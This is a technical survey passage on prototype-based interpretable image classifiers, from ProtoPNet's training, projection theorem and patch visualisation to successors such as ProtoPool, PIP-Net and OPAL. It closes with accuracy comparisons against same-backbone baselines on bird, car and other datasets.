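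ProtoPNet also produces a score sheet when it is wrong. In an earlier version of the paper, Chen and colleagues show a Wilson's warbler that the network misclassified as a prothonotary warbler, by 18.698 points to 15.979. One of the prothonotary prototypes matched the bird's head with a higher similarity than two of the Wilson's prototypes that matched the same area. An ordinary classifier would give only the two totals. The score sheet shows which similarities contributed to the mistake, but it doesn't explain why the backbone gave this warbler's head a vector so close to the wrong species.

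### Training the features and the prototypes

Training has three stages. In the first, an optimiser adjusts the backbone, the added layers and the prototypes together, while the weights of the last layer stay fixed. The objective has three terms:

$$\text{CrossEntropy}+\lambda_1\,\text{Clst}+\lambda_2\,\text{Sep}.$$

Cross-entropy is the usual penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. The other two terms organise the space of latent patches. Write $P_{y_i}$ for the ten prototypes of the correct class of training picture $i$. The cluster cost is

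$$\text{Clst}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \min_{p_j\in P_{y_i}}\ \min_{u,v}\ \lVert z^{(i)}_{u,v}-p_j\rVert^2 ,$$

and the separation cost is

$$\text{Sep}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \min_{p_j\notin P_{y_i}}\ \min_{u,v}\ \lVert z^{(i)}_{u,v}-p_j\rVert^2 .$$

For each picture, the cluster cost uses only the smallest of the 490 distances between the picture's 49 patches and the ten prototypes of its own species. It is low when every picture has at least one patch near one of those prototypes. The separation cost uses the smallest distance between the picture's patches and the 1,990 prototypes of other species, but with a minus sign, so it is low when even the closest of those prototypes is far away.

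Without these terms, a prototype could lower the classification error while lying far from every image patch in the space. Li and colleagues had seen a similar problem when they removed the two terms that pulled their prototypes and training images together. The decoded prototypes no longer looked like real images.

The separation cost's coefficient is one-tenth the size of the cluster cost's. Chen and colleagues used 0.1 and 1 in the earlier version of their paper. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021), which reused the published version's settings, gives 0.08 and 0.8, though it writes the minus sign differently.

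The fixed weights of the last layer have a similar purpose. In each class's score, the class's own prototypes have a weight of 1 and all other prototypes have a weight of −0.5. If the two sparrow heads were the only prototypes, the clay-colored sparrow would score $3.954-0.5\times1.447=3.23$ and the Brewer's sparrow would score $1.447-0.5\times3.954=-0.53$. Similarity to the wrong species' prototypes lowers the correct species' score, and since the optimiser cannot change the weights at this stage, it can reduce that penalty only by changing the features or the prototypes.

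Training requires only a species label for each picture. Nobody marks the heads and wings, so people add names like "head prototype" after looking at the patches. No term in the objective requires the ten prototypes of a species to each represent a different part, or to be on the bird at all. Chen and colleagues found some prototypes that matched green background. They point out that green foliage makes a seabird less likely but can also mislead the network, because many species live in the woods.

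The first stage begins with a warm-up of five passes through the training pictures, in which the optimiser changes only the added layers and the prototypes so that randomly initialised parts don't disrupt the pretrained backbone. After that it changes the backbone too, at a much lower rate. The training set has only about 30 photographs per species, which Chen and colleagues expanded to about 1,200 by rotating, skewing, distorting and flipping them. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) still uses the same sequence of warm-up, joint training, projection and last-layer training.

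In *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, Moffett, Willard and colleagues describe prototype networks as highly sensitive to their training settings and attribute part of this sensitivity to the use of squared distance. Carmichael and colleagues found that the original ProtoPNet code set aside no validation images and used test-set accuracy to help decide when to stop training, which tends to make the reported accuracy too high.

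### Projection onto training patches

After the first stage, the prototypes are near some latent patches but not equal to any of them, so there is nothing exact to show a user. Projection, the second stage, replaces each prototype with the closest latent patch from the training pictures of its own class:

$$p_j\leftarrow\underset{z\in\mathcal Z_j}{\arg\min}\ \lVert z-p_j\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\mathcal Z_j$ contains all latent patches from that class. With about 30 photographs per species and 49 patches in each, a prototype has roughly 1,470 candidates. According to the instructions for *ProtoPNet*, the code package by Chen, Li and colleagues, this step uses the original photographs and leaves out the distorted copies, so that users see real pictures.

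Each prototype is now identical to the feature vector of a known patch in a training photograph. This is the main difference between ProtoPNet and a network that only learns 2,000 reference vectors. Anyone with the model and the training photographs can check the match by passing the photograph through the backbone again.

Two prototypes of one species can come from the same patch. Chen and colleagues give the example of a common tern, where two of the three highest-scoring prototypes are duplicates, each with a weight of 1.323. They suggest treating the pair as one prototype with a weight of 2.646. This doesn't change the species' total score, but it means the species has fewer than ten distinct prototypes.

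### When projection leaves a prediction unchanged

Moving the prototypes changes the similarities, and so it could change the predictions. Chen and colleagues prove a theorem about when it doesn't. The theorem applies to one picture at a time, and the network must have classified that picture correctly before projection. It has these conditions:

- For each prototype, the picture's closest patch is the same before and after projection.
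- Projection moves each prototype only a short way compared with its distance from that closest patch. For prototypes of the wrong classes, the limit works out at just under a fifth of the distance.
- Every prototype of the correct class is less than 1 away from some patch of the picture, which means a similarity above about 0.69.
- All classes have the same number of prototypes, and the last layer gives each class a weight of 1 on its own prototypes and 0 on the rest.

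Under these conditions, the correct class loses at most

$$\Delta_{\max}=m'\log\bigl((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\bigr)$$

points, and no other class gains more than that. Here $m'$ is the number of prototypes per class, and $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the prototypes may move. If the correct class was ahead by at least $2\Delta_{\max}$ before projection, it is still ahead afterwards.

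The proof bounds the change in one similarity at a time. If a prototype of the correct class moves by a small fraction of its distance from the patch, the squared distance grows by a factor of at most $1+\delta$. By the similarity formula and the third condition, its similarity then falls by at most $\log((1+\delta)(2-\delta))$. Summing this bound over the class's prototypes gives $\Delta_{\max}$.

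The theorem requires a large margin. With ten prototypes per class, $2\Delta_{\max}$ is between 13.9 and 16.2 points, whatever the value of $\delta$. The woodpecker in the table won by 15.85 points, so even that clear case would be near the borderline, though the comparison is rough because the weights in the table are not exactly 1 and 0. Chen and colleagues also describe a common tern that scored nearly as many points for black tern as for the correct species. The theorem would give no guarantee for an image like that, and fine-grained classification is difficult because of such close calls between similar species.

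The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a prediction can easily stay the same after projection without meeting them. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that projection will preserve accuracy on a whole test set. It also assumes that the weights on other classes' prototypes are 0, when they are actually −0.5 at the time of projection. Carmichael and colleagues list several later designs that leave out projection, usually because it lowers accuracy, so the loss can be noticeable in practice.

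The theorem's conditions also don't cover what the patches look like. A prototype may move a tiny distance in feature space and land on a patch that a person would describe quite differently.

### Refitting the last layer

The third stage freezes everything except the last layer and adjusts its weights to minimise

$$\text{CrossEntropy}+\lambda\sum_{k}\ \sum_{p_j\notin P_k}|w_{k,j}| .$$

The second term penalises the 398,000 weights that connect classes to other classes' prototypes. These weights start at −0.5, and the penalty pushes them towards zero. Chen and colleagues want to avoid reasoning by elimination, in which a bird gets points for one species because it lacks the features of another. Such reasoning can be accurate, but it would be hard to follow with 1,990 prototypes to rule out.

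This stage does not penalize the weights on a class's own prototypes, so they can move away from 1. The woodpecker's weights moved to 1.180, 1.127 and 1.108. Chen and colleagues report that this stage also improves accuracy after projection.

The problem is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum. Lipton asked for training procedures with guarantees of this kind, and this is the only stage of ProtoPNet's training that has one. The guarantee covers only the weights, not the features or prototypes, which come from the ordinary, non-convex training of a deep network. Because the backbone stays frozen, the prototypes remain identical to their training patches.

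After training, developers can prune some of the prototypes. On the bird data, some ProtoPNets were slightly more accurate than baselines with the same backbone, and others were slightly less accurate.

### Drawing a prototype as a patch

To show a prototype, or the latent patch that matches it, as part of a photograph, ProtoPNet uses the following procedure:

1. It computes the similarity between the prototype and all 49 latent patches of the photograph.
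2. It enlarges this 7-by-7 map to 224 by 224 with bicubic interpolation, which fills in smooth values between the original points. The result is a heat map with one value per pixel.
3. It finds the 95th percentile of these values and draws the smallest rectangle that contains every pixel above it.

The network uses this procedure to draw a rectangle around the prototype in the training photograph and another around the matching part of the new photograph. The user sees the two rectangles side by side, usually with the heat map.

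The top 5% of a 224-by-224 picture is about 2,500 pixels, the area of a 50-by-50 square. Each grid position corresponds to a 32-by-32 square, so the rectangle is always larger than one grid cell. It can be much larger if two distant positions have almost equal similarities, because the top 5% may then include pixels in both places, and the rectangle must cover everything between them.

The heat map looks smooth only because its 50,176 pixels are interpolated from 49 measured values. Carmichael and colleagues warn that non-experts may take it for a pixel-by-pixel measurement.

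This drawing procedure is separate from the classifier, so resizing or removing the rectangles would not change the points ProtoPNet gives. The score sheet is part of ProtoPNet's computation, but a separate method adds the pictures afterwards, much like a post-hoc explanation. *CaBRNet, an open-source library for developing and evaluating Case-Based Reasoning Models* (2024) offers enlargement of the similarity map as one of five ways to draw the same prototype. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) found that enlarged maps produce less faithful patches than two of the alternatives.

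### Which steps a person can check

A user with only the score sheet can multiply each similarity by its weight, add up the points and compare the totals. The winning class has ten rows, plus any small contributions from other species' prototypes. The user can also look at each prototype's source photograph and judge whether it is a good example of the species, or whether the rectangle is on a branch.

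Someone with access to the model can easily inspect the 49 distances behind each similarity and confirm that the network used the smallest and applied the formula correctly. A full check of one picture would involve 98,000 distances, which is impractical by hand but easy for a computer. They can also delete a prototype and recalculate the totals to find its exact contribution to the decision.

A developer can trace a classification back only as far as the latent patches. The distance between a patch and a prototype is a sum of squared differences, so the developer can find which of the 128 or more numbers contributed most to it. But those numbers aren't labelled with what they represent, so this doesn't show whether two heads matched because of their markings or their background.

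It is also uncertain which part of the image the information in a latent patch comes from. Carmichael and colleagues calculated that in most backbones used for prototype networks, every latent patch depends on the entire image. The lowest figure they found was for VGG-19, where a patch depends on about 70% of the image on average. *Keep the Faith* (2023) concludes that ProtoPNet's explanations are well defined but give no insight into how the model transformed the image.

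## How later prototype networks changed the design

Most successors to ProtoPNet keep the pretrained backbone and change what comes after it, usually to fix one defect at a time. Some fixes also changed what a prototype is, and a few newer networks store nothing that a user could trace to a single training photograph.

### Too many prototypes

ProtoPNet gives each species its own prototypes, even though many species share features such as yellow feathers. The separation cost can also push the prototypes for a Henslow's sparrow's eye and a Lincoln's sparrow's eye far apart, even though the two eyes look much the same.

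Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2020), in *ProtoPShare*, merged such duplicates after ordinary ProtoPNet training. They compared the scores that two prototypes $p$ and $q$ produce, and ignored the distance between their vectors. If $s_p(x)$ is the max-pooled similarity of prototype $p$ on training picture $x$, their measure is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_x \bigl(s_p(x)-s_q(x)\bigr)^2}.$$

It is high when both prototypes give nearly the same score to every training picture. The method then repeats three steps:

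1. Find the most similar pairs, enough to remove about 5% of the prototypes.
2. Delete one prototype from each pair and add its last-layer weights to those of the other, so that both species now use the one that remains.
3. Refit the last layer.

In one example, eighteen prototypes from seventeen species merged into one that apparently represents a belly brighter than the wings. In a small study, 57 people compared pairs of prototypes picked by this measure with pairs that were closest in feature space. Of their 285 answers, 195 favoured the measure's pairs as more consistent and 61 favoured the closest pairs. Rymarczyk and colleagues also adapted Chen and colleagues' projection theorem to show when a merge leaves a prediction unchanged. But the adapted theorem covers only prototypes that are close together in feature space, and the measure's main advantage is that it finds similar prototypes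 that are far apart.

The user sees the same kind of score sheet as before. It isn't much shorter, because each species still uses about ten prototypes, but there are fewer prototypes to learn in total. One drawback is that the evidence for a Henslow's sparrow may now be a picture of a Lincoln's sparrow.

ProtoPShare needs a trained ProtoPNet to start from. *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2021) removed this requirement with ProtoPool, which learns during training which prototypes each species should use. For birds, each species has ten slots to fill from a shared pool of 202 prototypes. Each slot starts with an equal weight of about 0.005 on every prototype, and its score is the weighted average of their similarities. By the end of training, nearly all of a slot's weight is on one prototype.

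ProtoPool starts from mixtures because gradient descent can't adjust an all-or-nothing choice. It computes the weights $y_i$ of a slot with the Gumbel-softmax function:

$$y_i=\frac{\exp\bigl((q_i+\eta_i)/\tau\bigr)}{\sum_m \exp\bigl((q_m+\eta_m)/\tau\bigr)} .$$

Here $q_i$ is the slot's learned score for prototype $i$, $\eta_i$ is random noise and $\tau$ is a temperature. Lowering $\tau$ magnifies the differences until one prototype has almost all the weight. Using an ordinary softmax instead lowered accuracy on cars by 24 points. A further penalty makes two slots of the same species less likely to share a prototype. At test time ProtoPool rounds every weight to 0 or 1, so users never have to interpret a mixture of prototypes.

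ProtoPool also changes the similarity score. ProtoPNet uses only the best match, so a foliage prototype can score highly on a picture filled with foliage. ProtoPool subtracts the average similarity across the grid from the highest. In one example, the maximum is 6.10 and the average is 0.52, which gives a score of 5.58, whereas foliage that filled the picture would score close to zero. Because the score now depends on the whole grid, the two displayed patches no longer account for it. A close-up filled with striped feathers could score lower for stripes than a photograph taken from further away.

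Shared prototypes can also reveal which classes the network treats as similar. For example, nine car classes share a prototype that Rymarczyk and colleagues describe as a convex tailgate. Most of the nine are luxury cars, but one is the Fiat 500.

A year before ProtoPool, *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) replaced the score sheet with a decision tree. Each node of their ProtoTree has one prototype that is not tied to any species. The network finds the latent patch closest to that prototype, at distance $d$, and sends the picture to the right ("present") with weight $e^{-d}$ and to the left ("absent") with weight $1-e^{-d}$. The clay-colored sparrow in the ProtoPNet example was 0.14 from its own species' head prototype and 0.55 from the Brewer's sparrow's. In a ProtoTree, these distances would send 87% and 58% of the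 weight to the right.

During training, ProtoTree sends every picture down every branch. The picture's weight at a leaf is the product of the weights along the path, and each leaf has its own set of probabilities for the 200 species. The prediction is the weighted average of these probabilities. A tree of height $h$ has $2^h-1$ prototypes, so a tree of height 9 starts with 511. Nauta and colleagues then prune the leaves whose highest probability is barely above 1 in 200, along with any nodes that this makes unnecessary. About 200 prototypes remain. ProtoTree needs no cluster or separation costs, and it projects its prototypes only once, at the end.

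A complete explanation of a prediction from this soft tree would have to include every leaf. Nauta and colleagues therefore convert it into a hard tree, in which each image follows a single path, and they report no loss of accuracy. The user sees about eight yes-or-no questions. For example, the tree classifies a bird with a red chest and a black wing, but no black stripe near the eye, as a scarlet tanager.

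Nauta and colleagues regard reasoning from absence as an advantage because it requires fewer prototypes and resembles human reasoning. In the ProtoPool paper, Rymarczyk and colleagues object that a tree could call a bird a sparrow merely because it lacks red feathers, a long beak and wide wings, although many other species lack them too. A hard tree that takes the likelier branch at each node is also sensitive to small changes, because it counts a part as present up to a distance of 0.69 and as absent beyond that. A tiny change near this limit can send the picture to a different set of species, but would barely affect ProtoPNet's totals.

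### Redundant and rigid prototypes

Having fewer prototypes overall doesn't ensure that a species' prototypes differ from each other. *Diverse by Design* (Lin and Wright, 2026) shows a ProtoPNet in which six of a species' ten prototypes match nearly the same wing pattern. For the American goldfinch, five of the ten match the background.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Image Recognition by Constructing Transparent Embedding Space*, tried to prevent this with geometry. Their network, TesNet, gives each class ten prototypes of length 1 and scores a latent patch $z$ against a prototype $b$ by the inner product $z\cdot b$. If the rows of the matrix $B_c$ are the prototypes of class $c$, the training penalty

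$$\lVert B_cB_c^{\top}-I\rVert_F^2$$

is zero when all ten are at right angles to each other. Wang and colleagues found that ProtoPNet's prototypes are correlated and TesNet's are nearly orthogonal.

The ten prototypes of each class span a ten-dimensional subspace, and a second penalty pushes the subspaces of different classes apart. The subspaces can't all be at right angles to one another, because TesNet's vectors have only 64 or 128 numbers. A 64-dimensional space has room for only six such subspaces, and there are 200 classes.

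TesNet still produces a score sheet and replaces each prototype with the best-matching training patch from its class. The vectors of real patches don't have to be at right angles, so this replacement may undo some of the separation. Because TesNet scores matches by inner product, a patch can score higher than the prototype's own source patch if its vector has the same direction but is longer, which can't happen in ProtoPNet. Two prototypes at right angles can also represent the same part of a bird, since one could match the colour of the wing and the other its stripes.

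Lin and Wright's own network, DAPL, computes separate features for each of a species' ten prototypes. It adds an attention layer with ten heads, each of which produces its own grid with 16 numbers per position. The first head serves only the first prototype of every species, the second head only the second, and so on. Lin and Wright expect different heads to pick up different patterns, and they describe this as a constraint built into the architecture. But the architecture doesn't seem to guarantee diversity by itself. Training also penalizes a head when its features match other heads' prototypes too well, and Lin and Wright found that the prototypes weren't diverse enough when this penalty had a very low weight.

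DAPL has an optional penalty that discourages its prototypes from matching the background. The penalty requires a mask that marks the bird in each training picture, whereas ProtoPNet needs only species labels. DAPL's explanations are like ProtoPNet's but less repetitive. However, its attention layer makes the features harder to locate, because it mixes information from all grid positions before the network compares the features with prototypes.

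*Deformable ProtoPNet* (Donnelly, Barnett and Chen, 2022) made prototypes less rigid. A prototype that covers one fixed block of the grid can't adapt when a bird turns its head or spreads its wings. In this design, each prototype is a small square arrangement of vectors that can shift separately. An extra layer predicts the shifts from the picture's features, and the network adds up the similarities at the new positions. The user sees several small boxes per prototype, each linked to the corresponding box in a training picture, which shows more exactly which parts matched. However, the layer that predicts the shifts is another learned function that the user can't follow.

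### Prototypes without a clear meaning

A prototype can differ from all the others and still make no sense to a person. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues illustrate this in *PIP-Net* with clip-art pictures of two children who are happy if there is a sun or a dog and sad if there is neither. A person would want one prototype for the sun and another for the dog. ProtoPNet's training only requires pictures of the same class to have patches near the same prototypes, so it could learn one prototype that matches both. The classifications would be correct, but the explanation might present a dog in one picture as a match for a sun in another.

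PIP-Net first learns its prototypes without class labels. Each channel of the backbone's output serves as a prototype, so the network stores no separate prototype vectors. With a ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone, the output is a 26-by-26 grid with 768 channels. At each grid position, a softmax turns the 768 numbers into probabilities that the corresponding image patch belongs to each prototype.

Pretraining uses two altered copies of the same picture. If $z'$ and $z''$ are the probabilities for the same patch in the two copies, the alignment loss is

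$$-\log(z'\cdot z''),$$

averaged over the grid. When both copies give the same prototype a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.2. When both divide their probability evenly between the same two prototypes, it is 0.69, even though the copies agree perfectly. The loss therefore rewards clear choices as well as consistent ones. A second loss encourages every prototype to appear somewhere in each batch of pictures, because otherwise the network could assign all patches to a single prototype.

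Max pooling gives each prototype a presence score between 0 and 1, and each class's score is a weighted sum of these presence scores. The weights can't be negative, and training drives more than 99% of them to zero. For a picture of a bird, the user sees about four prototypes that support the predicted species, each with example patches from the training pictures.

PIP-Net can also abstain by giving every class a score near zero. Nauta and colleagues tested this with a network for cats and dogs, using thresholds that accepted 95% of pet pictures. The network wrongly accepted 0.9% of car pictures and 12.9% of bird pictures.

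PIP-Net can't distinguish one spot from five because max pooling discards the number of matches. No single patch defines a prototype, so users have to work out its meaning from a gallery of patches. That meaning depends partly on how the designers altered the two copies of each training image used in pretraining. If the copies differ in colour, for example, training encourages the network to ignore colour. Nauta and colleagues chose alterations that would still leave the copies looking similar to a person, so the training relies on a judgment about human perception.

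Even a consistent prototype can be ambiguous. One red belly may match another because of its colour, shape or texture. LucidPPN, which Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues presented in 2025, has one branch that processes a greyscale version of the picture and another that processes only its colours. Users can see how much each branch contributed to a match, although the greyscale branch still combines shape with texture. Carretero and colleagues point out that LucidPPN depends on a separate model, PDiscoNet, to find the object's parts during training. If PDiscoNet draws the edge of the belly in the wrong place, LucidPPN's prototypes could reproduce the error.

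### Transformer backbones

These designs mostly use convolutional backbones. Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024) adapted prototype networks to vision transformers in *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-Based Vision Transformers*. Their network, ProtoViT, uses the feature vectors that the transformer computes for each square of the picture as latent patches. Each prototype is a small group of vectors, which the network matches to image patches one at a time. It finds the closest vector and patch, sets both aside and repeats, considering only patches near those it has already matched. It can also learn to drop vectors that a prototype doesn't need.

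Like Deformable ProtoPNet, this design shows the user several small matching regions that can move relative to each other, but it has no extra layer to predict the shifts. Because the backbone is a transformer, a box around a bird's beak shows only the matching vector's position in the grid, and that vector can also include information from elsewhere in the image.

### Complicated training

ProtoPNet needs three training stages, and many of its successors add penalties whose strengths someone has to tune. Carretero and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to a moving target, since the prototypes and the features they must match change at the same time. In OPAL, they fix the prototypes before training begins. For birds it works as follows:

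1. A small learned layer converts the backbone's features into 1,000 channels, five for each species.
2. At each grid position, a softmax makes the 1,000 values add up to one.
3. Max pooling keeps the highest value $s_k$ of each channel and its position.
4. The network rescales these 1,000 values into a vector $z$ of length 1 and predicts the species whose anchor is closest to it.

The anchor $a_c$ of species $c$ is $1/\sqrt5$ in that species' five coordinates and 0 everywhere else. With 1,000 dimensions, OPAL has enough to put all the species at right angles to one another, while TesNet had too few. Training takes a single stage and uses only cross-entropy loss.

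The distance to an anchor is simpler than it looks. Since both vectors have length 1,

$$\lVert z-a_c\rVert^2=2-2\,z\cdot a_c=2-\frac{2}{\sqrt5\,\lVert s\rVert}\sum_{k\in c}s_k .$$

The length $\lVert s\rVert$ is the same for every species, so the model predicts the species with the largest sum of five channel values. Anyone can check a prediction by adding five numbers per species. The scores are less useful as a measure of confidence, because by the published formula the final softmax can't give any of 200 species a probability above about 2%.

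The softmax in step 2 pushes the five channels of a species to peak at different grid positions. If one channel has a value of 0.9 at some position, the others must share the remaining 0.1. Carretero and colleagues measured how often a class's channels peak at the same position, on a scale from 0 (all different) to 100 (all the same). The averages on five datasets were between 72 and 94 without this softmax and below 5 with it.

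The anchors also give more weight to evidence spread evenly over the five channels. Evidence of the same overall strength in a single channel counts for only 45% as much, so the design suits a bird with several distinctive parts better than one with a single unmistakable mark. When Carretero and colleagues used ten channels per class, a few drifted to uninformative areas or the background.

OPAL shows the user five boxes on the new picture, one for each channel of the predicted species. Next to each box, it shows patches where the same channel peaked in other pictures of that species.

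### Whether OPAL still has prototypes

After projection, a ProtoPNet prototype is the feature vector of one training patch. An OPAL prototype is instead a single 1 and 999 zeros, so comparing $z$ with it just reads off one channel. Carretero and colleagues prove that any set of perpendicular directions with no negative entries is the set of OPAL prototypes in some order, and that the learned layer can absorb the reordering. They offer the proof as a justification for their choice, but it also implies that the directions contain no information about birds.

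That information is entirely in the backbone and the layer that produces the channels. The weights for each channel are the closest thing OPAL has to a learned prototype, because the layer compares them with every latent patch by an inner product. But OPAL never projects these weights onto a training patch. Its prototypes are channels, like PIP-Net's, except that OPAL assigns them to species in advance.

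OPAL's example patches are not part of its calculation, unlike the training patches that ProtoPNet displays. The five values and their grid positions are exact, but users have to guess from the examples what each channel responds to, as they would with an ordinary network.

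## Accuracy compared with the same network without prototypes

Nearly all the papers introducing these designs report accuracy on CUB and compare it with that of an ordinary network. In 2019 the reported difference was a small loss on most backbones, and by 2026 it was a consistent gain. Some of this progress is real, but some comes from comparing newer designs with weaker baselines.

### The 2019 results

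Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet and an ordinary classifier with each of six backbones, using the same augmented set of cropped bird photographs. The accuracy figures are averages over three runs.

| Backbone | ProtoPNet (%) | Same-backbone baseline (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1 | 74.6 | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0 | 75.1 | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2 | 82.3 | −3.1 |
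| ResNet-152 | 78.0 | 81.5 | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2 | 80.5 | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1 | 82.2 | −2.1 |

The standard deviations between runs are 0.4 points or less, so most of these differences are too large to be chance. ProtoPNet is 0.8 points less accurate on average, but prototypes raised accuracy for the two weakest baselines and lowered it for the other four. The baselines vary by 7.7 points and the ProtoPNets by only 4.1, as if the prototype stage kept every backbone close to 80%. A developer who could choose any of the six backbones would get 82.3% from the best ordinary network and 80.2% from the best ProtoPNet.

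On Stanford Cars, Chen and colleagues report that ProtoPNet's accuracy differs from the baseline's by at most 3 percentage points. ProtoPNet's scores may be slightly too high, because its code used test accuracy to help decide when to stop training.

The VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-161 versions of ProtoPNet scored 72.7%, 74.4% and 75.7% on full photographs, which is 4 to 6 points lower than on cropped ones. Chen and colleagues compared these results with published classifiers, most of which scored between 81.0% and 86.5% on full photographs.

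### What an ensemble costs in readability

To close this gap, Chen and colleagues added together the class totals of three ProtoPNets. On cropped photographs, an ensemble built on VGG-19, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 reached 84.8%, 4.6 points more than its best member. The three full-photograph networks together reached 80.8%. On Stanford Cars, an ensemble reached 91.4%.

The claim that ProtoPNet is on par with some of the best deep models rests on these ensembles. It holds for cropped bird photographs and for cars, where the ordinary classifier B-CNN scored 85.1% and 91.3% respectively, but not for full bird photographs, where the best classifier in the comparison was 5.7 points ahead. Combining ordinary networks usually improves their accuracy too, but the comparison doesn't include an ensemble of the three baselines.

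Chen and colleagues argue that the ensemble remains interpretable because a sum of score sheets is still a score sheet. The arithmetic is no harder to follow, but there is three times as much of it, with 30 prototypes per species and 6,000 in total. To see why the ensemble preferred one sparrow species to another, a user has to read 60 rows. Rows from different members aren't quite comparable either, because each backbone has its own feature space. A similarity of 4 from the VGG-19 member doesn't necessarily mean as good a match as a 4 from the DenseNet member.

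### OPAL's tables

Carretero and colleagues compared OPAL and earlier designs with an ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny classifier on CUB, Cars, Pets, Stanford Dogs (120 breeds) and Oxford Flowers (102 categories).

| Accuracy (%) | CUB | Cars | Pets | Dogs | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Tiny baseline | 84.2 | 87.8 | 91.0 | 85.3 | 95.6 |
| ProtoPNet | 79.2 | 86.1 | 80.9 | 77.4 | 92.1 |
| ProtoPShare | 74.7 | 86.4 | 81.2 | 74.1 | 90.3 |
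| ProtoTree | 82.2 | 86.6 | 75.0 | 58.9 | 17.5 |
| TesNet | 84.6 | 92.6 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 83.4 |
| ProtoPool | 85.5 | 88.9 | 80.8 | 71.7 | 92.7 |
| PIP-Net | 84.3 | 88.2 | 92.0 | 80.8 | 91.8 |
| LucidPPN | 81.5 | 91.6 | 92.1 | 79.5 | 95.0 |
| OPAL | 85.6 | 90.3 | 92.8 | 86.9 | 96.1 |

The older designs look much worse here than they did on birds. On Pets, four of them are between 10 and 16 points below the baseline. ProtoTree is 26 points below it on Dogs and 78 points below it on Flowers. Its 17.5% accuracy on Flowers is probably due to failed training rather than to the use of decision trees, since every other design scores at least 83%. Carretero and colleagues note that ProtoTree also scored low on Dogs and Flowers in the LucidPPN experiments.

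OPAL was more accurate than the baseline on all five datasets, by 1.6 points on average. Carretero and colleagues then repeated the comparison on nine backbones, and OPAL was at least as accurate as its baseline in 39 of the 45 pairs of networks. The average gain was 2.9 points and the largest loss was 1.0. The added layer averages about 2.4% of the backbone's parameters, so its size is unlikely to explain the gains.

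The gains vary widely between datasets, however. Averaged over the nine backbones, they are 7.6 points on Cars, 4.5 on CUB, 1.1 on Pets, 1.1 on Dogs and 0.4 on Flowers. Cars and CUB account for more than 80% of the total gain, and the baseline results on both are strange. Larger versions of ConvNeXt would normally be at least as accurate as smaller ones, but on Cars the Tiny baseline scores 87.8%, the Small one 83.9% and the Base one 82.1%. On CUB, the ResNet-50 baseline scores 72.6%, below the 2019 baseline for VGG-16 and almost 10 points below the 2019 baseline for ResNet-34, a smaller network of the same family.

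### One ResNet-50, three scores

*DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) lists an ordinary ResNet-50 at 83.9% on CUB, which is 11.3 points above Carretero and colleagues' baseline and 3.1 points above OPAL on the same backbone (80.8%). Cropping can't explain the difference, because it should raise accuracy, and it was Carretero and colleagues who cropped their bird photographs, while Zimmermann and colleagues used the full ones.

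Zimmermann and colleagues credit their baseline to *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group. *QPM* describes an interpretable classifier without prototypes that represents each species by five of 50 shared features. The ordinary ResNet-50 in that paper scored 86.6% on cropped pictures of birds. Both groups started from ImageNet weights and shrank the pictures to 224 by 224 pixels, but their training differed in almost every other respect.

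| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Carretero and colleagues | Norrenbrock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on CUB, cropped | 72.6% | 86.6% |
| Accuracy on Cars | 71.9% | 92.1% |
| ImageNet weights | newer set (V2) | older set (V1) |
| Feature grid | 7 by 7 | about 28 by 28 |
| Optimiser | Adam, constant learning rate | stochastic gradient descent, falling learning rate |
| Pictures per update | 64 | 16 |
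| Passes through the training data | 30 | 150 |

Carretero and colleagues also held back a fifth of the training images to choose which version of the network to keep. Their ResNet-50 therefore received about 2,200 weight updates on CUB, compared with about 56,000 for the other ResNet-50.

Neither group changed these settings one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most. The short training is an obvious candidate. The finer grid could also help, because it separates small markings that a 7-by-7 grid would blend together. This works somewhat like a higher resolution, even though the input pictures are the same size. The choice of weights may also matter. Norrenbrock and colleagues avoided the V2 set because its features were already very specific to the ImageNet classes, and such features might adapt less easily to birds.

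OPAL compares less well against the better-trained baseline, an ordinary ResNet-50. The baseline reaches 86.6% on cropped birds, which is higher than OPAL on eight of its nine backbones. The exception is OPAL on the largest EfficientNet, which has five times as many parameters as the ResNet-50 and reaches 86.9%. On Cars, the baseline is more accurate than OPAL on all nine backbones.

Carretero and colleagues trained OPAL and its baselines in the same way, as a same-backbone comparison requires, and OPAL might also improve with five times as many passes through the data. But the same training settings can suit one network better than another, and these seem to have left the ordinary networks undertrained on birds and cars. The experiments show that OPAL is more accurate than an ordinary network with the same backbone after a short training run, but not that it would beat a well-trained one.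 The baselines seem better trained on Pets, Dogs and Flowers, perhaps because ImageNet already contains many dog breeds and the backbones had less left to learn. OPAL's average gain on those three datasets is 0.9 points.

### Where OPAL's gain comes from

Carretero and colleagues also removed parts of OPAL to see what each contributes. One variant kept the fixed class anchors but dropped the softmax competition and the max pooling, and averaged each channel over the whole picture instead. Its scores can no longer be traced to one place in the picture, so most of the explanation is lost, but its accuracy is only slightly lower. On ConvNeXt-Tiny it averages 90.1% over the five datasets, against 90.3% for the full OPAL and 88.8% for the ordinary baseline.

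About four-fifths of the 1.6-point gain therefore comes from the anchors, which any classifier could use, interpretable or not. Similarly, Kriuk and Sobhy found that their high-resolution classifier lost most of its advantage once the baseline had the same training objective. OPAL's localised parts add only about 0.3 points over the variant with anchors, which suggests that tying every score to one place in the picture need not reduce accuracy.

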